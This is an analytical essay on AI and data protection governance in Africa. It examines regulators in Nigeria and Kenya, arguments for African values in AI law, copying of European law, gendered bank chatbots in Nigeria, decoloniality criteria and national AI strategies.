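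In August 2026 the Nigerian government also ordered every federal ministry, department and agency to appoint a data protection officer, as Diarra (2026) reports in *Nigeria Forces Every Government Agency to Appoint a Data Protection Officer*. The government needed to do this three years after the act, which suggests that many had not complied. The order is narrower than what Eke and colleagues wanted, since these officers deal only with personal data. Ogundapo (2026), in *Nigeria created over 27,000 jobs in data compliance sector*, reports the commission's claim that data compliance work has created more than 27,000 jobs in under three years, but this, like the 2020 survey, is a regulator's account of its own success.

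Kenya's office had enough funding by 2023 to open regional branches in Mombasa and Nakuru. Nigeria has tried one of the white paper's suggestions, partnership with private companies. In June 2026 its commission launched a two-year programme, with Meta's support, to raise awareness of data protection and strengthen compliance and institutions. The programme followed the 2025 settlement of the commission's case against Meta, which was separate from the consumer authority's case, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). It may pay for work the commission could not otherwise afford, but it also gives the commission a reason to stay on good terms with a company it regulates. Eke and colleagues were concerned about dependence on government but did not discuss the risk of dependence on business.

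## What African law for AI should contain

Even a well-funded, independent regulator can enforce only the rules that lawmakers write. Akintoye and her co-authors want those rules to reflect African values.

### The argument from African values

In the introduction to *Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke and colleagues claim that words such as "privacy", "fairness" and "trust" mean different things in different cultures, which would make ethical principles for AI depend on where their writers come from. They cite a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, which compared 84 guidelines on AI ethics and found eleven principles, including transparency, privacy and solidarity. None of the 84 came from Africa or dealt with African conditions, though Africa has its own moral traditions that bear on these principles. Eke and colleagues therefore regard a global debate without African voices as epistemic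 injustice, which means unfairly discounting people as sources of knowledge. They conclude that governments and developers should build African values into AI policy and into the systems themselves.

The review gives some support to the claim about meaning, because it found that the same word often had different meanings in different guidelines. But none of the guidelines was African, so these differences don't show that Africans understand privacy or fairness differently from Europeans. Evidence for that would have to come from Africa, and the short introduction offers very little.

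The charge of injustice also needs more support. An organisation would have acted unfairly if it ignored African proposals, but perhaps not if it received none, and Eke and colleagues say they do not focus on the reasons for Africa's absence. The absence was also less complete by the time their book appeared. Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of its contributors from South Africa, had chaired the expert group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which member states adopted in November 2021.

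Eke and colleagues also argue, more practically, that people may reject systems built on values they don't share. For example, a health app that discusses a diagnosis only with the patient may be of little use in a household where relatives decide on treatment together. This seems a better reason for a legislature to act, partly because officials can test it by asking users.

In the 2022 white paper, Eke and colleagues looked for African values in the data protection rules of their five countries and in the work of the five regulators. They found references to autonomy, justice, transparency and accountability, but none to solidarity or interconnectedness, which they consider African principles. This finding concerns the wording of the rules more than their effect. A law could promote solidarity without using the word, for example by making companies share the benefits of data with the people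 who supplied it. Solidarity is also hardly unique to Africa, as it is one of the eleven principles in the 84 guidelines from elsewhere.

A legislature writing African values into law would also have to decide whose values to use. Eke and colleagues accept in their introduction that African societies "cannot be described as monolithic", but believe that many communities hold similar values under different names. In later work, Akintoye and her co-authors mention Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people become who they are through others, along with the Igbo idea of *umunna* (kinship) and the Swahili *ujamaa* (familyhood). All three stress community, but agreeing that community matters would settle few disputes about a particular AI system.

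In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) doubt that 55 countries could ever agree on a common vision for governing AI, and think any attempt would need wide participation and careful work. They also introduce an article by Nanjala Nyabola, who criticises superficial uses of Ubuntu and wants more attention to inequality within Africa, especially as it affects women. Agreeing on a vision is easier for a national legislature, which can consult its own public, although a country like Nigeria also contains many traditions. This counts against the white paper's preference for a single continental law, at least where the rules depend on values.

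### Copying European law

Mauritius modelled its Data Protection Act of 2017 on the GDPR and on Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. In the white paper, Eke and colleagues call this commendable but worry that the act may not suit the country's social and cultural conditions. They don't identify any provision that fits badly. Similarity to European law could help Mauritius get the EU recognition it is seeking, which would make it easier for local companies to receive data from Europe. The Mauritian regulator can also learn from European decisions on similar wording.

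The case against copying is better developed for AI. In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u write that African AI strategies often follow the EU's approach, and argue that governments should ground regulation in African realities instead. Yilma and Wodajo give an example of uncritical borrowing. The African Union's AI strategy lists the EU's AI Act, a Canadian act and a British regulation as emerging best practices, but Canada had not passed its act and Britain had not formally introduced a regulation.

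They also describe Ethiopia's draft AI law, which largely follows the EU's act. The draft sorts AI systems by risk, bans some and sets criminal penalties. It would give regulatory powers to the Ethiopian AI Institute, a state body whose mandate already includes developing and marketing AI products. The institute could therefore supervise its own competitors, and a list of risks borrowed from Europe would not prevent that. This is a more concrete example of the dangers of copying than the white paper's worry about culture, because the problem lies in the institution that would apply the rules.

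Many African states left the Malabo Convention unratified while they passed statutes inspired by European instruments. Yilma and Wodajo expect the same to happen with AI because the African Union has not offered a clear model of its own.

### Chatbots in Nigerian banks

In their chapter of *Responsible AI in Africa*, Borokini, Wakunuma and Akintoye examine how gender equality applies to chatbots. They searched bank websites, social media and news reports for chatbots used by the 22 commercial banks listed by Nigeria's central bank. By December 2021, ten of the banks had a chatbot or had previously had one. They judged which gender a bank had given its chatbot from the chatbot's name, its avatar (the picture that represents it) and other descriptors, such as pronouns.

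The names alone were a poor guide to gender, since six were neutral, three were female and one was male (Leo, at United Bank for Africa). "Temi", for instance, begins several Yoruba names for both men and women. The avatars were clearer. Seven looked female, one looked male, and two banks used a robot or no avatar. The authors conclude that seven of the ten chatbots were female, although they class Ecobank's Rafiki as neutral in their table, which would make the total six.

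They argue that chatbots like these, always polite and available, reinforce the idea that women should serve others. Sterling Bank, for example, promoted its chatbot Kiki as one that never ignores a message. They link such choices to the shortage of women in technology, citing a report that only 18% of Nigeria's software developers are women. But they did not interview developers or customers, so their study is good evidence of how banks presented their chatbots and much weaker evidence of why they did so or what effect it had. They rely mainly on a 2019 UNESCO report and research from other countries for their claims about the effects.

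The authors recommend that developers ask whether a chatbot needs a gender at all and have guidelines for gender-equal design. They suggest that developers could also create characters that break stereotypes, such as Leo, who does customer service, a job people associate with women. They want the government to adopt gender-inclusive policies and banks to bring more women into their departments. They also question whether banks should be buying chatbots when unemployment is high and the banks could hire and train more staff.

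None of this creates a specific legal duty. The authors warn that commitments to gender equality in technology policy often disappear when officials write and apply the regulations. A rule would have to state who must do what. Nigeria's central bank might, for example, require banks to give chatbots a neutral name and avatar unless they had tested another design with customers and could justify it. An inspector could check compliance by opening the app and asking for the test results. Data protection law would help little, because giving a chatbot a woman's name uses nobody's personal data.

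The inspector would also need local knowledge, since a foreign reviewer might not know that "Ada" is an Igbo name for a first daughter. Applying the rule would therefore require Nigerian evidence, even though many countries share the value behind it. Without research on how customers respond, it is hard to say whether the rule would be worthwhile.

### Solidarity and individual privacy

Solidarity is harder to turn into a duty than gender equality because it doesn't specify who owes what to whom. A legislature could begin with procedure, for example by letting a women's association bring one complaint for all the women a biased lending algorithm had turned down. None of the 20 laws that Raji and colleagues studied provides for such class actions. Akintoye and her co-authors do not propose this procedure, but it would give solidarity a definite legal effect.

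Other uses of group values could harm individuals. If the law treated a diagnosis as a matter for the whole family, a woman with HIV could lose the confidentiality she needs. In their 2025 work on decoloniality, Akintoye and her co-authors say that AI may need to respect "collective privacy" in communal societies, but they don't say what should happen when a group and one of its members disagree.

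Lawmakers could let a community add to individual protection but not take it away. A village could then refuse to give a company data about its residents as a group, but its elders could not consent on behalf of a resident who objected. In Kenya, where the constitution guarantees privacy, a rule allowing such consent would probably face a court challenge.

### Decoloniality as a requirement

In the last chapter of *Trustworthy AI*, Wakunuma, George Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke propose adding decoloniality to the requirements for trustworthy AI in Africa. An expert group set up by the EU had listed seven requirements, including human oversight, safety, privacy and transparency. The chapter compares decolonisation to making a stranger leave the house, and decoloniality to repairing the damage and ensuring that it doesn't happen again.

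The authors see the damage as partly economic. Technology companies collect data from Africans, often without adequate consent, and make money from it elsewhere. Kenyan workers label data for low pay, and people in the Democratic Republic of Congo mine cobalt for AI hardware in unsafe conditions. The authors also object that facial recognition makes more errors on darker skin, and that a few companies in the United States, Europe and China control most AI research and infrastructure.

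They ask developers to use data that represents African populations, support local languages, involve communities in design and pay local workers fairly. Companies that use African minerals should share the profits. Lawmakers should make decoloniality an essential part of AI regulation, protect the intellectual property of local creators, and require transparency, accountability and fairness.

To judge compliance, the authors suggest five criteria:

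- how well the data and the development team represent the population;
- how far local communities take part;
- whether the system respects local languages, needs and values;
- what it does for the local economy and society;
- who owns or controls the data.

Impact assessments, audits, certification and community surveys could supply the evidence. The authors admit that measuring diversity might become a box-ticking exercise and say they are not offering a complete framework.

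Some of these criteria are much easier to check than others. Suppose a company sells Ghanaian farmers an app that identifies crop diseases. An auditor could count the Ghanaian languages it supports, find out who owns the photographs used to train it and compare the pay of the people who labelled them with local wages. The auditor would find it far harder to judge whether the app reflects "interconnectedness", another of the criteria. The criteria also include no thresholds, so two careful auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the app passes. Lawmakers would have to decide how many languages are enough and what counts as fair pay.

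The chapter also suggests building systems that keep data stored, processed and owned in the country where it was collected. This conflicts with the white paper's warning against restricting data to one jurisdiction. The white paper also includes Eke and colleagues' figure that South Africa had 54% of the continent's data-centre floor space, so a duty to store data at home could be expensive for most other countries. A country could perhaps keep legal control of its data while allowing storage abroad, but the chapter does not explore this.

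### Strategies and binding laws

African governments have published many more AI strategies since 2022, when Wakunuma and colleagues found them lagging. Mauritius had the first in 2018, and nearly a dozen countries had one by late 2025, according to Yilma and Wodajo. Ghana's cabinet approved a strategy in February 2026, and Zimbabwe launched one the following month.

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Yilma and Wodajo argue that it was mainly meant to support Africa's position in negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital technology. They point out that Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the African Union Commission, described the strategy as an advocacy instrument. Its drafters did most of the work in a few months. They proposed continental ethics and advisory boards and encouraged states to write their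 own strategies, but set out no clear path to a treaty or legislation.

Mahamat had also spoken of Africa's "cultures, beliefs and values". Yilma and Wodajo see little room for these in the finished compact, whose main results on AI were plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

A strategy can lead to binding law. The EU published its AI strategy in 2018, six years before its AI Act. In late 2025, Yilma and Wodajo found AI bills pending in only two African countries, Morocco and Ethiopia. Kenya's bill reached the Senate in February 2026. But some African data protection statutes already contain binding rules on AI. Adams and colleagues report in their 2026 index that Ethiopia's 2024 act requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and lets people contest decisions made without human involvement.

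The index scores countries out of 100 on responsible AI. The average is 27 in the Global South and 55 in the Global North. Countries in the South have policies on an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition, but they account for only 9 of the 76 cases in which rules became enforceable. The figures for the South include Asia and Latin America and end in September 2025, so they are only a rough guide to Africa's position now.

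Adams and colleagues also found that 47 of the 135 countries had a policy on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, but that few required developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems to local conditions. An African country that required this by law would go further than most countries.

### "Development" as a regulatory aim

Many African strategies present AI as a means of development. Ugwumba argues in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that this aim cannot guide regulators because it supports both sides of every dispute. The African Union's strategy, for example, asks foreign partners to help speed up the use of AI but also warns that foreign technology may undermine national sovereignty. An official could cite it to justify either approving or rejecting a contract with a foreign cloud provider.

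Ugwumba also thinks the language of development hides conflicts of interest. The drafters of Nigeria's 2025 strategy acknowledged guidance from a Google report that recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would benefit Google's cloud business. Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop where the strategy took shape, and Google committed $2.1 million to a fund supporting its implementation.

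The Nigerian case is a good reason to worry about company influence, but it doesn't show that the concept of development was responsible. A government short of money and expertise might have accepted the same help while pursuing any other aim. A statute can also combine a vague aim with precise rules by mentioning development in its preamble and setting out exact duties in its main text.

Ugwumba's objection to vague concepts applies equally to the values Akintoye and her co-authors favour. Solidarity could be a reason to share Nigerian health data with researchers in Ghana, or to keep it from foreign companies that might profit from it. If a statute required solidarity without defining it, a company could probably defend either choice.

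### Elements of a law

The table lists what the co-authored work supports and whether the authors present each element as a matter for law or only as ethics.

| Element | Where it appears | How the authors present it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and properly funded regulators | White paper | Law |
| Rules for data that is not personal | White paper | Law |
| Transparency, accountability and fairness in AI | Decoloniality chapter | Law, but without detailed standards |
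| Decoloniality | Decoloniality chapter | Law, but without a legal definition |
| Intellectual property protection for local creators | Decoloniality chapter | Law |
| African values such as solidarity | White paper and 2023 introduction | Recommended for rules and policy, but worded only as ethics |
| Local ownership and storage of data | Decoloniality chapter | Ethics: a design proposal and a test for assessors |
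| Local languages, representative data and community involvement | Decoloniality chapter | Ethics |
| Fair pay and a share of mining profits | Decoloniality chapter | Ethics |
| Gender-equal chatbots | Chatbot chapter | Ethics: design guidelines and general government policy |

Of the elements presented only as ethics, fair pay may be the easiest to turn into law. Ugwumba suggests requiring the same minimum wage for outsourced AI workers as for equivalent domestic roles, and a labour inspector could check compliance against payroll records. But a country that acted alone might lose the work. Ugwumba says Meta moved its content moderation to Accra after lawsuits in Nairobi. The case for the common African rules that the white paper prefers is therefore stronger for pay than for culture, because a company could not escape a shared minimum by moving to a neighbouring country.
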